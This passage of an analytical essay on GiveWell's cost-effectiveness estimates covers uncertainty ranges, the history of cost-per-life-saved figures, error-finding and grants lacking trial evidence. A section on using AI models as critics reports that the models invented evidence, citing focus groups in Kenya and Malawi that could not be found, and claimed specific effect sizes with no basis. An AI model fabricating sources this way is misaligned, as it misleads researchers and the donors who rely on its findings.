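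In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Rao tried a different penalty. Rao pulled each charity's simulated result towards a common prior of 0.01 units of value per dollar, about three times GiveWell's cash benchmark, and moved the most uncertain results furthest. New Incentives fell from second place to last among the four Top Charities. The objection about double counting applies here too, because Rao's simulations already included GiveWell's discounts. Rao no longer endorses all of the article's arguments.

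Rao found that the ranking did not change when the simulation included only an eighth of the estimated uncertainty, but that New Incentives came third when it included a quarter. This matters even if GiveWell never adopts a penalty, because a funder that sets ranges for only some inputs will understate its uncertainty, and may do so unevenly. A programme with a wide margin of error in its trial would look riskier than one whose main weakness is a guess without a range. GiveWell's plan to set ranges only for key inputs has this flaw, although the flaw does less harm while GiveWell ranks programmes by its best guess.

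### How far to trust a range

GiveWell was slow to publish the ranges it had promised. In *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their...*, an anonymous forum user who had counted GiveWell's grants up to June 2024 asked whether any of its published work included a full simulation. Alex Cohen of GiveWell replied that it should have added ranges to its final results but had not. He said GiveWell had run into problems with the full analysis and had published updated models without it. He promised a 25th-to-75th percentile range for the final result in each Top Charity report and in new reports, but said GiveWell did not plan to model the uncertainty in every input.

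GiveWell's September 2025 lookback on the chlorine dispensers gives a range for the final result, but the range reflects uncertainty about only one input, the effect on child deaths. The range made little allowance for the large error in the chlorine use figures that outside surveys later revealed. GiveWell's 2026 range for vitamin A seems to describe how the effect varies between places, not how uncertain GiveWell is about the effect in any one place.

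If GiveWell's percentiles are well calibrated, about half of the true values should fall between them. GiveWell can't check this for most inputs because it never learns the true values. It does later measure costs and the number of people reached, so it could compare those with its ranges, but it typically did not publish ranges when it made the grants it has since reviewed.

A simulation varies only what is already in the model, so even perfectly calibrated inputs can't show that the model has the wrong structure. GiveWell made this point against Haber's proposal, and its later work on cash transfers illustrates it. In GiveWell's 2024 estimate for Rwanda, the transfers cost about $174 per unit of value if only the recipients' own gains are counted, which is within Nolan's 95% range of $131 to $1,185. Adding the gains to neighbours, the child deaths averted and the other effects reduces the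 cost to about $91, below that range. The comparison is rough because Nolan's figure was not specific to Rwanda. But no reasonable range around the old 5% deduction for harm to neighbours would have included the large gain that GiveWell now counts.

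## Why the cost of saving a life keeps changing

GiveWell's best-known estimate is the cost of saving a life. In January 2007, when GiveWell was a part-time project, one of its founders estimated it at $50 for a charity that treated diarrhoea. GiveWell now estimates that its Top Charities save a life for every $3,500 to $5,500.

The two earliest figures in the table below come from Timelines' online chronology, *Timeline of GiveWell*. An archived GiveWell page gives the $820 for Population Services International (PSI), which sold subsidised nets. The 2012 figure is from GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2012). Two online discussions, *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets* and *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life*, record the $3,340 and the 2020 range. The $4,500 is from GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021).

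| Date | Charity or programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Nets, using a charity's own numbers | $200 |
| January 2007 | PSI, treatment for diarrhoea | $50 |
| 2008–2009 | PSI, nets | $820 (range $623 to $2,367) |
| April 2011 | VillageReach, vaccine delivery | $545 |
| 2012 | Nets | just under $2,300 |
| Mid-2010s | Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), nets | $3,340 |
| November 2020 | Top Charities | $3,000 to $5,000 |
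| 2021 | Nets | $4,500 |
| 2022–2024 average | AMF, nets | $5,500 |
| 2022–2024 average | New Incentives, vaccination | $4,500 |
| 2022–2024 average | Malaria Consortium, medicine | $4,000 |
| 2022–2024 average | Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A | $3,500 |
| May 2026 | AMF, nets in the DRC | about $4,100 |

The last figure divides GiveWell's $276 million grant by the 67,000 deaths it expects the grant to avert. For 2025, dividing all the money GiveWell directed by the 86,000 lives it expects to save gives about $5,000 per life. But that total includes grants that did not aim mainly to reduce deaths, and GiveWell did not count lives saved by those grants. The grants it did count must therefore have cost less than that per life on average.

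### The world, the data and the model

Some revisions reflect changes in the world. Most trials of nets took place in the 1980s and 1990s, when child mortality in Africa was much higher. When GiveWell rechecked its figure for nets in 2012, it decided that the fall in child mortality might call for a relatively small adjustment. Its later estimate of $3,340 per life saved adjusted for both lower child mortality and insecticide resistance.

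GiveWell's 2021 example shows how much the death rate matters. A donation of $4,500 buys about 1,000 nets, which protect 1,431 people. The nets reduce the expected number of deaths among them from about 12 a year to 11.4. This saves 1.3 lives over the life of the nets, which GiveWell reduces to one because other funders might have paid for them. If the death rate without nets were a quarter lower, and nets prevented the same share of deaths, the cost per life saved would rise from $4,500 to $6,000.

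Aid cuts can lower the cost of saving a life. If other funders had so little money that GiveWell halved its deduction for what they would have funded anyway, the same $4,500 would save about 1.15 lives, at $3,900 each.

The estimated cost of saving a life can change within months when new data come in. In August and December 2024, GiveWell made vitamin A grants that covered several of the same places. The last two columns below show the cost per life saved divided by the cost of reaching one more child.

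| Place | Cost per life, August | Cost per life, December | Children reached per life, August | Children reached per life, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | $9,924 | $3,101 | 2,700 | 1,370 |
| Cameroon | $14,611 | $9,333 | 3,280 | 2,690 |
| DRC | $5,843 | $2,523 | 2,780 | 1,660 |
| Guinea | $12,056 | $6,609 | 1,830 | 1,810 |
| Adamawa, Nigeria | $6,600 | $9,648 | 1,760 | 3,320 |

Cameroon is the clearest case, because GiveWell has said that a new estimate of child mortality lifted the programme above its threshold. The number of children the charity had to reach to save one life fell by 18% and the cost of reaching each child fell by 22%, which together cut the cost per life by 36%.

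GiveWell doesn't explain the other changes in its spreadsheet, and it used a newer version of the model for the December grants, so some of the changes may come from the model rather than new data. In Guinea, almost all of the improvement came from cheaper delivery. In Adamawa, delivery also became cheaper, but the cost per life saved rose by almost half. GiveWell has lowered its estimate of vitamin A deficiency in Nigeria, which would raise the cost per life saved.

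A figure can also change because GiveWell adds a factor to its model. In 2010 the philosopher Leif Wenar criticised the $820 estimate for PSI, and GiveWell reprinted his argument on its archived page. Wenar pointed out that GiveWell had used only four inputs, all supplied by PSI: the number of nets, the chance that someone used a net, the chance that a used net saved a life, and the budget. He asked whether another agency would have handed out the same nets, or whether the Global Fund would have replaced a missing donation.

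GiveWell's models now include a deduction for this. In the 2021 example, the deduction raises the cost of saving a life from about $3,500 to $4,500, although nothing about the nets or the malaria has changed. GiveWell has sometimes revised its models quickly. It published five versions of its main model in 2017, three of them between 27 October and 27 November.

### A different charity

The estimate rose from $545 to almost $2,300 mainly because GiveWell began to recommend a different charity. VillageReach, its top-rated charity from 2009 until late 2011, had run a pilot project that delivered vaccines to clinics in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province. GiveWell compared vaccination rates there with those in neighbouring Niassa and gave VillageReach credit for the difference. On that basis, the charity spent about $41 for each additional child fully vaccinated.

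To convert vaccinations into lives, GiveWell used a ratio from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work on the cost of health programmes. There, about $15 per vaccinated child corresponded to $200 per death averted:

$200 × 41 ÷ 15 ≈ $545

GiveWell called this a conservative estimate. VillageReach's own figure of $5.76 per child would have given about $77.

Both parts of the calculation soon looked weaker. In September 2011 GiveWell confirmed serious errors in the same reference work's estimate for deworming, and it began to reconsider using figures whose full calculations were not public. It then re-examined the pilot and found that many clinics' stock records were missing (GiveWell, 2012). It guessed that those clinics were more likely to have run out of vaccines. A newer survey also showed a larger rise in vaccination in Niassa, where VillageReach had not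 worked. In VillageReach's favour, vaccination rates had stayed flat in most other provinces.

Foreign donor money might also explain the rise in both provinces. GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* reports that foreign donors began paying into common funds for Mozambique's health ministry around the year 2000. Cabo Delgado and Niassa may have spent more of this money on vaccination than other provinces did, but GiveWell could not find data to check this.

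If VillageReach caused only half of the extra vaccinations, the cost per life saved would double to about $1,090. If it caused none, the pilot saved no lives. GiveWell did not settle on a new figure in that post, but it concluded that AMF and the deworming charity SCI were "solidly better giving opportunities" and that this had been true even while it was recommending VillageReach. By then its recommendation had brought VillageReach more than $2 million.

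GiveWell had already ranked other charities above VillageReach in November 2011 because it thought VillageReach had no short-term need for money. AMF's higher cost per life did not count against it much, since GiveWell gave such estimates "only limited weight" at the time and had more confidence in the evidence for nets.

The figure can also change when the same charity works somewhere else. Malaria Consortium's grants in the 2024 metrics year ranged from about $3,000 per life in Nigeria to $9,500 in South Sudan. GiveWell funds the best opportunities first, so it expects its future grants to become less cost-effective, perhaps quickly if its funding grows fast. The average cost per life would then rise even if every programme worked as well as before.

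### Why the multiple of cash can move separately

The cost per life saved counts only deaths, so a lower estimate of the income gains from nets would reduce their multiple of cash but leave their cost per life saved unchanged. Giving more moral weight to a child's life would raise the multiple without lowering the cost of saving a life.

Correcting a mistake can also change the cost per life without changing the multiple of cash. A GiveWell log records a correction to cost-per-life figures that had wrongly left out some adjustments. The correction changed the multiple of cash by 0% in all eight columns.

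The difference between two programmes can therefore look much larger on one measure than on the other. GiveWell estimated that malaria medicine in Burkina Faso saved a life for about $3,100 in 2024, and it scored the programme at 18x. Nets in Uganda cost about $5,000 per life saved, or 60% more, but their score of 15.5x was only 14% lower.

In 2012 GiveWell also tried to combine all of a programme's benefits into a cost per "equivalent life saved". For deworming, the estimate ranged from $31 to $25,000, depending on judgment calls. Such a figure looks like a cost per life saved but may not include any averted deaths.

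### Why different years are not like for like

The amounts in the table are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by a little over a third between 2012 and 2024, so the $2,300 for nets in 2012 is about $3,100 in 2024 dollars. The increase to $5,500 is about 1.8-fold after adjusting for inflation, compared with 2.4-fold before.

GiveWell has also changed which costs and deaths it counts. According to an archived GiveWell page, its estimates generally included direct costs from every funder, but the $545 estimate for VillageReach left out government spending. GiveWell's 2012 update on AMF gave a cost per child's life saved, whereas the 2021 example counts everyone protected by a net.

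The recent figures are averages over three years of grants. GiveWell does not recalculate old grants when its model changes, so one average can combine results from several versions of the model. Both the $9,924 and the $3,101 for Burkina Faso come from the years covered by the vitamin A average of $3,500. That average also includes grants in Niger at $953 per life saved and in Côte d'Ivoire at $17,271.

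Published estimates can also lag. In April 2025, a GiveWell page still gave a range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, based on 2021 figures. The range for 2022–2024 is the same but covers different grants.

GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current Top Charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. It has not calculated the effect of individual grants from before 2020, so it assumes that money from 2009 to 2019 was about as cost-effective as money from 2021. GiveWell considers this conservative because it thinks these programmes have probably become less cost-effective over time. A donor who gave to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2012 saw an estimate of about $2,300 per life saved, but GiveWell now counts that gift at the higher 2021 cost.

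### Learning, or a number that never deserved trust

The revisions could show that GiveWell's method has improved. Many have identifiable causes, and GiveWell now accounts for the behaviour of other funders, as Wenar said it should. After finding the deworming errors, it also learned to ask for the raw data behind a charity's key charts, which it had not usually done before. The revisions have also become smaller. The figure for nets rose about fourfold from 2006 to 2008–2009, then almost threefold by 2012, and by 20% to 45% at each later step in the table.

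The figure for nets rose in all five revisions. If each estimate had been a fair best guess, later revisions should have been about as likely to lower it as to raise it, and five rises in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. This test is too harsh, because inflation and the move to more expensive places would raise the figure even if GiveWell's judgment were perfect. But those causes can't explain most of the early increases, which suggests that GiveWell was too optimistic.

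The early figures deserved very little trust. GiveWell took much of the information from charities or from a reference work it had not checked, and it left out important questions about what would have happened anyway. The later figures have held up better. GiveWell once said it could not confidently tell charities apart if their cost-effectiveness differed by less than a factor of two or three, and the rise from $2,300 to $5,500 is within that margin even without adjusting for inflation. A donor could reasonably have used the 2012 figure to conclude that nets save a life for thousands of dollars rather than tens of thousands, but not to choose between two charities at $2,300 and $3,300.

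After rechecking nets in 2012, GiveWell warned readers that the episode was another example of how hard it is to have high confidence in an estimate of the cost of saving a life. In an early post, GiveWell argued that even if 90% of PSI's activities achieved nothing, saving a life would still cost only $10,000, which was cheap enough to matter morally. That argument supports giving to PSI over not giving at all, but it doesn't help a donor choose between charities. GiveWell also reported that its extra research in 2012 had not changed any of its main recommendations, though the VillageReach case shows that further research sometimes did.

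GiveWell now relies on these estimates more than it used to. In August 2022 it said that it did not assess charities "only—or primarily" on cost-effectiveness, but by April 2025 it called cost-effectiveness the most important input in evaluating a programme's impact. It therefore matters more whether the figures have become more accurate or only more stable.

GiveWell could explain part of the change by re-estimating a sample of old grants with its current model and what it now knows about conditions at the time. Comparing the results with the original estimates would show how much of each rise in cost came from better data and methods, and comparing them with estimates for recent grants would show how much came from changes in the world and in the places GiveWell funds. If the method has been improving, corrections to newer grants should be smaller and go in both directions. Repeated upward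 corrections of similar size would mean that GiveWell is still missing something.

Even small, balanced corrections would not prove that the estimates are close to the truth, because successive models can contain the same mistake, as can a prediction and its lookback. Checking for shared mistakes requires measurements of deaths that don't depend on the model, such as the survey comparison for net campaigns in the DRC. GiveWell has such measurements for few of its programmes.

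## How errors are found

GiveWell has few measurements of deaths to compare with its estimates, so it finds most of its errors by rechecking its own work or asking others to check it.

### The public list of mistakes

GiveWell keeps a public list of its mistakes, last updated in November 2025. It includes mistakes that might make donors reconsider giving and leaves out small research errors that staff have corrected. Many entries don't involve models. In 2007, for instance, the founders promoted GiveWell in blog comments and emails, and in some of them deliberately hid who they were.

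GiveWell finished its 2014 cost-effectiveness analyses later in the year than it wanted and warned at the time that it was not highly confident in them. Early in 2015 it discovered errors in its analysis of Development Media International, a charity that broadcasts health advice. It responded by making its models easier to follow and giving cost-effectiveness work more priority. Because the analyses were late, GiveWell had also advised Good Ventures, a large foundation, before completing them. It later concluded that it should probably have suggested more money for AMF and less for GiveDirectly.

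In November 2018 GiveWell made two errors in the spreadsheet it used to divide money among charities. It counted one funding gap twice, and so recommended $10.4 million instead of $10.3 million for Deworm the World, a programme run by Evidence Action. It also forgot to add a 10% overhead charge to part of Malaria Consortium's needs, which understated them by $480,000, but this made no difference because GiveWell did not have enough money to fill that gap anyway. Deworm the World reported the double counting, although it had gained from it, and GiveWell planned to take $100,000 off a later grant.

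Once someone noticed these slips, anyone with the spreadsheet could easily work out the right answer, but noticing them is partly luck. In 2014 a new analyst updated GiveWell's report on cash transfers and accidentally changed one of its conclusions. A summer analyst checked the page, and GiveWell published it. A colleague who had worked on an earlier version noticed only after publication that the page misstated GiveWell's view.

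Outsiders can check only what GiveWell publishes. In 2018 it admitted that it had kept most of its reviews of programmes since 2016 private because it had not taken the time to prepare them for publication. It has since improved, publishing 50 grant pages in the first eight months of its 2025 metrics year, more than in all of 2024. But in November 2025, 22 grant pages were still unpublished more than three months after approval.

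### Paying outsiders to look

GiveWell's 2022 Change Our Mind Contest offered prizes for finding flaws in its research. The two winning entries were Haber's argument for penalising uncertainty and Romer and Romer Present's new estimate for chlorine. Więcek praised the idea of the contest in *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, arguing that a funder of this size should gladly pay for an improvement of even a fraction of a percent. A tenth of one percent of the roughly $340 million that GiveWell granted in 2024 is about $340,000.

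Some critics found problems by trying to reproduce GiveWell's results. McGuire and colleagues arrived at twelve doubts this way, ten of them about particular inputs. For example, they questioned the estimate that 34% of the value of mosquito nets came from the extra income children would earn later in life. GiveWell's researchers later noticed that this share ranged across programmes from 10% for New Incentives to 43% for nets. They now start from one estimate for malaria and adjust it for each programme, which gives shares of 20% to 32%.

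Field and Naik questioned how GiveWell modelled cash incentives for vaccination. GiveWell applied the same percentage increase to the whole population, but the most easily persuaded parents will probably come forward first, so later spending should persuade fewer. A peer reviewer had already raised this, and the reply was that the model estimated current cost-effectiveness. That answer is adequate for a programme of a fixed size, but GiveWell also uses the model to decide whether to expand the programme.

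### A health economist rebuilds the model

Alex Bates, the health economist who recommended threshold analysis, went through GiveWell's 2022 model cell by cell and then built his own version. He thought the model's biggest weakness, after its lack of uncertainty analysis, was its layout, which made errors easy to introduce and hard to see.

GiveWell's sheet for one charity often drew figures from the sheet for another. Malaria Consortium's effect on later income fed into the estimates for Helen Keller Intl and New Incentives, so updating it would change both estimates without warning. In the vitamin A calculation, Kenya's formula differed from the others in its row because Kenya needed its own correction. Anyone who rewrote the first cell and copied it across would have deleted that correction but left the notes describing it. Bates put all the inputs on three sheets instead of about twelve,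 and fitted the calculations for every deworming charity into 36 rows, where GiveWell had used 219 for one of them.

Bates also corrected what he believed were errors. Most charities' scores moved by 35% or less, but AMF's doubled from 10.5x to 21.2x, mainly because he added indirect malaria deaths that he mistakenly thought GiveWell had left out. He had used the same supposed omission to illustrate threshold analysis. In a point-by-point reply, GiveWell explained that its estimate for nets at the time started from trials that counted deaths from all causes, so it already included indirect malaria deaths. Its estimate for malaria medicine started from malaria cases, so GiveWell had to add indirect deaths separately. Bates accepted the explanation.

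GiveWell rejected most of the other alleged errors too, but it agreed with Bates about one piece of arithmetic. It had deducted 15% to allow for a 10% risk of misappropriated money and a 5% risk of false monitoring results. But false results can waste only the 90% that was not misappropriated, so the right deduction is 14.5%. GiveWell thought the issue could change some estimates by around 5% and did not fix it, because a change that small rarely affects a grant.

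GiveWell and Bates sometimes disagreed about what counts as an error. GiveWell divided a cash transfer among all 4.7 members of a household, but multiplied a dewormed worker's income gain by only two. It argued that a household may have several earners, so a 10% raise for one of them can't raise everyone's consumption by 10%. Bates thought this was reasonable on its own, but preferred to use one household size for both programmes and correct for multiple earners elsewhere, because using two different sizes favoured cash.

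Bates also asked why GiveWell reduced the benefit of nets where children already received malaria medicine, but did not reduce the benefit of the medicine where families had nets. GiveWell replied that IHME's estimates of malaria deaths already accounted for nets but not for the medicine. GiveWell's later correction for Borno showed that this was partly wrong. Bates had questioned the part of the model that contained the mistake, though he had not identified the mistake itself.

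Bates's overall verdict was favourable. He considered a small number of minor errors normal in a model this complex, and said they also occur in models that drug companies submit to regulators after spending several million dollars on them. His verdict is good evidence about GiveWell's formulas but weaker evidence about the inputs, because he often deferred to GiveWell on facts about the programmes.

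Bates was more surprised that nobody had suggested better designs before. GiveWell published almost everything, and he thought anyone with a few years' experience of modelling for drug companies could have given the same advice. He found the forum where people discuss such work only because a popular blog had advertised a contest there.

### Red teaming the Top Charities

In 2023 GiveWell's researchers and some outside experts spent two weeks on each of the four Top Charities, looking for ways the estimates might be too high or too low. According to GiveWell's *November 2024 Updates* (2024), they found nothing that seriously weakened the case for any of the four, but they identified four mistakes and ten neglected areas.

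The mistakes were relying on a single source for disease burden, underestimating how many people would get nets and other help elsewhere, ignoring overlap between programmes, and consulting too few outside experts. GiveWell already knew about the ten neglected areas but had put off working on them.

GiveWell predicted that fixing these problems would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million in new grants in 2024 and to drop a similar amount. In its December 2025 review, GiveWell estimated about $37 million in new grants and $20 million avoided, out of about $340 million. Both figures fall within the predicted range, but the top of that range was eight times the bottom, so the prediction was easy to get right. The totals also depend on how much credit GiveWell gives red teaming. For example, if it dropped a $10 million grant and gave red teaming 70% of the credit, it counted $7 million.

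By far the largest part came from checking burden data against several sources, and most of the rest came from talking to experts. GiveWell's researchers spent about 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before. At one conference, another funder made them doubt their figures for vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, and they set aside a possible grant of about $10 million.

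A red team can identify a weak assumption but misjudge the direction of the error. The team suspected that GiveWell was overvaluing New Incentives because vaccination rates in northern Nigeria were rising faster than GiveWell assumed, but the survey data suggested the opposite.

GiveWell also scored its progress on each issue from 0 (none) to 10 (resolved):

| Score | Issues |
|---|---|
| 8 | Checking burden data; consulting outside experts; consistency between models |
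| 7 | People who get help from other sources; overlap between programmes; changes in how well nets, drugs and vaccines work; what happens when vaccination incentives stop; worrying monitoring and cost data; outside checks on coverage and costs; doubts about vitamin A |
| 5 | Other ways to get people to use effective treatments; effects on other funders; simpler models |
| 4 | Factors the models may miss, such as the spread of disease |

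The lowest score mostly concerns vaccines, which also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of disease. GiveWell had feared it was understating the benefits by 40% to 100%. After talking to disease modellers, it now thinks this protection adds 10% to 25%. It has not studied similar effects across its other programmes.

Simplicity scored 5. The main model for nets had grown to 225 lines, and GiveWell thinks this complexity caused at least two errors. It has since published summaries of 15 to 25 lines for all the Top Charities. These help readers, but GiveWell has done little to simplify the models themselves.

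Some of the higher scores look generous. GiveWell gave itself a 7 for addressing its doubts about vitamin A, while conceding that it had not significantly reduced them. It has not paid for new surveys of vitamin A deficiency, which cost $1.5 million to $4 million per country, because its initial calculations suggested they would not be worth the money. It gave itself an 8 for consistency, although it had done no further systematic research on indirect deaths, whose treatment was one of the main inconsistencies the red team had found.

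### When programmes overlap

Someone who checked each model separately could miss the mistake about overlap, because each model could be correct on its own. In northern Nigeria, a child may receive a mosquito net, malaria medicine, vaccines, vitamin A and treatment for diarrhoea, from GiveWell's grantees or from others. Suppose two programmes would each prevent a fifth of child deaths if they worked alone. Together they would prevent 36%, not 40%, because one programme can't save a child whom the other has already saved.

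GiveWell now makes an explicit correction when other programmes are likely to reduce the deaths left to prevent by more than 10%. In Burkina Faso, for example, it considered how malaria vaccines would affect a net campaign. Children eligible for the vaccine accounted for about 60% of the deaths, the vaccine would reach about 60% of those children, and it would cut their mortality by about 40%:

60% × 60% × 40% ≈ 14%

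The vaccine would therefore prevent about 14% of the deaths before the net campaign began. Without the correction, GiveWell would have credited the nets with preventing some of those deaths.

Vitamin A's effect on deaths overlaps with that of azithromycin, an antibiotic that some countries give to all young children to reduce deaths. GiveWell's December 2025 review puts the effect of this overlap at 15% in two places and 20% in another. The 15% comes from a September 2024 analysis, which estimated that azithromycin would displace that share of vitamin A's effect. The 20% matches an earlier, rougher figure on the list of mistakes, so GiveWell probably forgot to update it. Part of the gap could also come from measuring the overlap differently, since ignoring a 15% loss overstates the remaining effect by about 18%.

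GiveWell estimates that each programme that indirectly prevents malaria deaths lowers the value of nets by about 5%, and that all of them together could lower it by up to 20%. It leaves this correction out because the figures are very uncertain and including it would hardly change the ranking of health programmes. The correction could still matter for individual grants. A 20% cut would have reduced the lowest-scoring location in the December 2024 net grant from 9x to 7.2x, below the 8x threshold that GiveWell generally used in 2025. GiveWell acknowledges that the correction could also affect comparisons between health programmes and those that raise incomes.

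Programmes can also interfere with each other directly. In one experiment, combining a common type of indoor spray with PBO nets killed fewer mosquitoes than using the spray alone. But charities can save money by working together. Handing out vitamin A during malaria medicine campaigns in Nigeria cut its delivery cost from $0.65 to $0.50 per supplement. An expert warned GiveWell that if those campaigns ended, it might be hard to move vitamin A back to the government health weeks that used to provide it.

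### AI models as critics

Two weeks of staff time per charity is too much to spend on every grant, so GiveWell tested whether AI models could do some of the work. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), published in January 2026, describes the trial, which ran from May to September 2025.

An AI model first wrote a 15-to-20-page summary of the academic literature on a programme. Researchers gave this to a second model along with GiveWell's report and internal documents. They prompted it to generate 20 to 30 criticisms, discard any that the documents already covered, and keep the 15 that were most novel and most likely to matter. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. Staff then reviewed the results. The whole process took them about 75 minutes per report.

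| Programme | Criticisms produced | Worth pursuing | Of which new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Mosquito nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimated that about 15% of the models' points were useful. Across the six programmes, staff had already thought of 11 of the 17 useful points, which suggests that they had noticed most of the problems a model of that generation could find. The share staff had noticed is probably higher, because the researchers had told the models to leave out anything already in the documents.

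The best of the new criticisms concerned malnutrition. Charities measure children at admission, often when they are thinnest, and again at discharge. Children's weight fluctuates, so some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agrees that this probably inflates its estimate and is looking for another way to model the programme. For water, ChatGPT's output included the problem that floods make water muddy, which weakens chlorine. For syphilis, it included studies that GiveWell had not read and the problem that untreated partners can reinfect women. In one Ugandan study, only 18% of partners received treatment.

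The models also invented evidence. One raised a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but it cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that GiveWell could not find and that the model could not substantiate when asked. The models also often claimed, with no solid basis, that a problem could lower cost-effectiveness by a specific amount, such as 15% to 25%. GiveWell thinks this may be because the models could not work with its large spreadsheets.

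One reader of GiveWell's forum post about the trial asked whether the same staff time would have been better spent reading the literature. GiveWell had not compared the two rigorously, but thought the models were worth using for syphilis and not for nets, which it had already studied thoroughly. The reader also suggested that a model might be repeating criticisms GiveWell had published elsewhere. GiveWell replied that the points it had already thought of did not appear in its public writing on those topics.

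*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026) blames the poor results of GiveWell's trial on its design. Its author divided the work among several AI agents. Some each looked for problems in one narrow area, another checked every citation, and another tested how the criticisms affected GiveWell's spreadsheet. For water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms survived these checks, with no invented evidence. The computing cost about $30. The author considered four of the criticisms critical. One of these, that chlorine does little against the parasite Cryptosporidium, had also come up in GiveWell's trial.

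This result is not comparable with GiveWell's 15% because GiveWell's staff judged whether each criticism was useful, while in the outside test, AI agents judged the work of other AI agents. The author acknowledges that a pass rate of about 90% may mean the filters were too lenient. He also used a Claude model, so a commenter asked how he could tell whether the improvement came from the design or from the model.

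Checking citations separately is still a sensible way to deal with invented evidence. A GiveWell researcher replied that GiveWell had since built its own multi-agent system, in which most agents criticize in different ways and a few handle quality control. The researcher said this system performed better than the one in the trial, but gave no figures. GiveWell's impression in December 2025 was that, even without the new system, newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%.

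### Errors that checking can't reveal

All these methods compare part of a cost-effectiveness model with something else, such as another cell, another data source or an expert's opinion. They can't find an error that is also in everything available for comparison. GiveWell once compared its rough estimate of the deaths that global malaria funding prevents with one from the Center for Global Development and found no meaningful discrepancy. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two estimates rely on different evidence. A check by an AI model is similarly limited if the AI relies on the same studies as GiveWell's researchers.

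New measurements can reveal errors that rereading misses. In December 2025 GiveWell wrote that its outside checks had not overturned the case for or against any grant. It later decided not to renew the dispenser grant, partly because of one of those checks, the outside survey of chlorine use.

Surveyors can test a household's water, but nobody can observe the deaths that would have occurred without a programme. GiveWell's red team noticed that the organisation had assumed far more indirect deaths for each direct death in its chlorine model than in its nets model. The difference doesn't show which ratio is wrong, and both could be. GiveWell has corrected an implausible figure for Lagos and now estimates that malaria contributes to about 75% of child deaths there. The new estimate is more plausible, but no check of the model can establish whether it is right.

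The red teaming totals of $37 million and $20 million also measure how much GiveWell's decisions changed, not whether they improved. Most of the new money went to Chad because GiveWell averaged two estimates of malaria deaths instead of using the lower one. If the lower estimate was closer to the truth, red teaming moved that money to where it would do less good, and GiveWell would still count the move as a result of finding an error.

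## GiveWell grants that lack direct trial evidence

GiveWell directed $95 million, about a quarter of its total, to programmes other than its Top Charities in 2024, and $303 million, or 71%, in 2025. In November 2026 it advised donors to give to its All Grants Fund, which can pay for any grant that meets its threshold, including pilots and research. For the previous three years it had let donors choose between its funds, and had recommended the Top Charities Fund to those who wanted the most certainty. GiveWell explains in *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* that it made the change for flexibility, since it expects to grant more than $1 billion outside malaria in 2027.

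Some of this money funds programmes that researchers have tested. For example, GiveWell recently funded WASHmobile, which brings water treatment supplies to households at high risk of diarrhoea. The programme did well in RCTs, but nobody has run it at scale in places as difficult as the DRC and South Sudan. Other grants are partly experiments. GiveWell's *Finding the Bottlenecks in Family Planning Access* describes about $20 million of grants intended to help people now and to guide larger grants later.

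Trial evidence is hardest to find when GiveWell pays to start a charity, change a law or run a study. No trial can show whether a particular government will pass a particular law, for example. GiveWell has to guess how likely the resulting programme is to happen, but it usually still uses measured effects to estimate how the programme would affect people's health.

### Starting new charities

GiveWell calls early support for new programmes incubation. In outline:

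value per dollar = chance of success × value at scale ÷ cost of the grant

A new programme's value at scale depends on how much money it could use and how much better it is than the next-best use of that money. A new charity exactly as good as AMF adds value only once donors have filled AMF's funding gaps.

GiveWell (2018) used this reasoning to support Evidence Action Beta, which tests promising programmes that no existing charity runs at scale. GiveWell has found that the choice of programme usually matters more to cost-effectiveness than anything else about a charity. For one incubator, it estimated a 30% chance of producing no new Top Charities and a 50% chance of producing one or two as cost-effective as AMF.

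In August 2022 GiveWell also backed an incubator at the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a large health organisation. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative* (2022) discloses that CHAI's new chief executive had been GiveWell's managing director until that year, and that GiveWell consulted him during its investigation. A guess about an organisation's chance of success is easier to bias than a trial result, so such ties matter more here than they would for nets.

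None of the four current Top Charities came from either incubator, but this doesn't mean the incubators failed. GiveWell now gives most of its money to other programmes, and CHAI's incubator has led to further grants.

GiveWell has also paid to improve programmes it doesn't fund. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI)* (2025) describes a three-year grant of about $5 million for better hiring and for a team to analyse CHAI's work. CHAI spends about $200 million a year on that work. If that spending is worth 2x cash on average, the grant would have to make three years of it about 4% more effective to be worth 10x. An improvement that small would be very hard to detect.

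### What a study is worth to a funder

GiveWell values research by how it might change later grants:

value of information = chance that the result redirects money × amount redirected × gain per dollar

Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* gives an example in which a $2 million study has a 30% chance of persuading GiveWell to move $10 million a year, for ten years, from programmes worth 10x to one worth 11x. Without discounting, the expected gain is 30% × $100 million × 1x, worth as much as $30 million given as cash, or 15x the cost of the study. Discounting future years at 4% lowers this to 12x.

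GiveWell used a fuller version for a trial of eyeglasses. Existing evidence suggested that glasses raise the incomes of people whose jobs require good eyesight, but GiveWell was unsure about everyone else. The trial would cost $4.8 million, of which GiveWell would pay $3.8 million. The table shows GiveWell's inputs, assuming its future threshold is 10x. "Borrowed" means that GiveWell took the number from another model or setting.

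| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's share of the cost | $3.8 million | Measured (budget) |
| Chance that the trial fails | 5% | Guessed |
| Chance that a completed trial puts glasses above the threshold | 70% | Guessed |
| Chance that GiveWell would fund glasses without a trial | 70% | Guessed |
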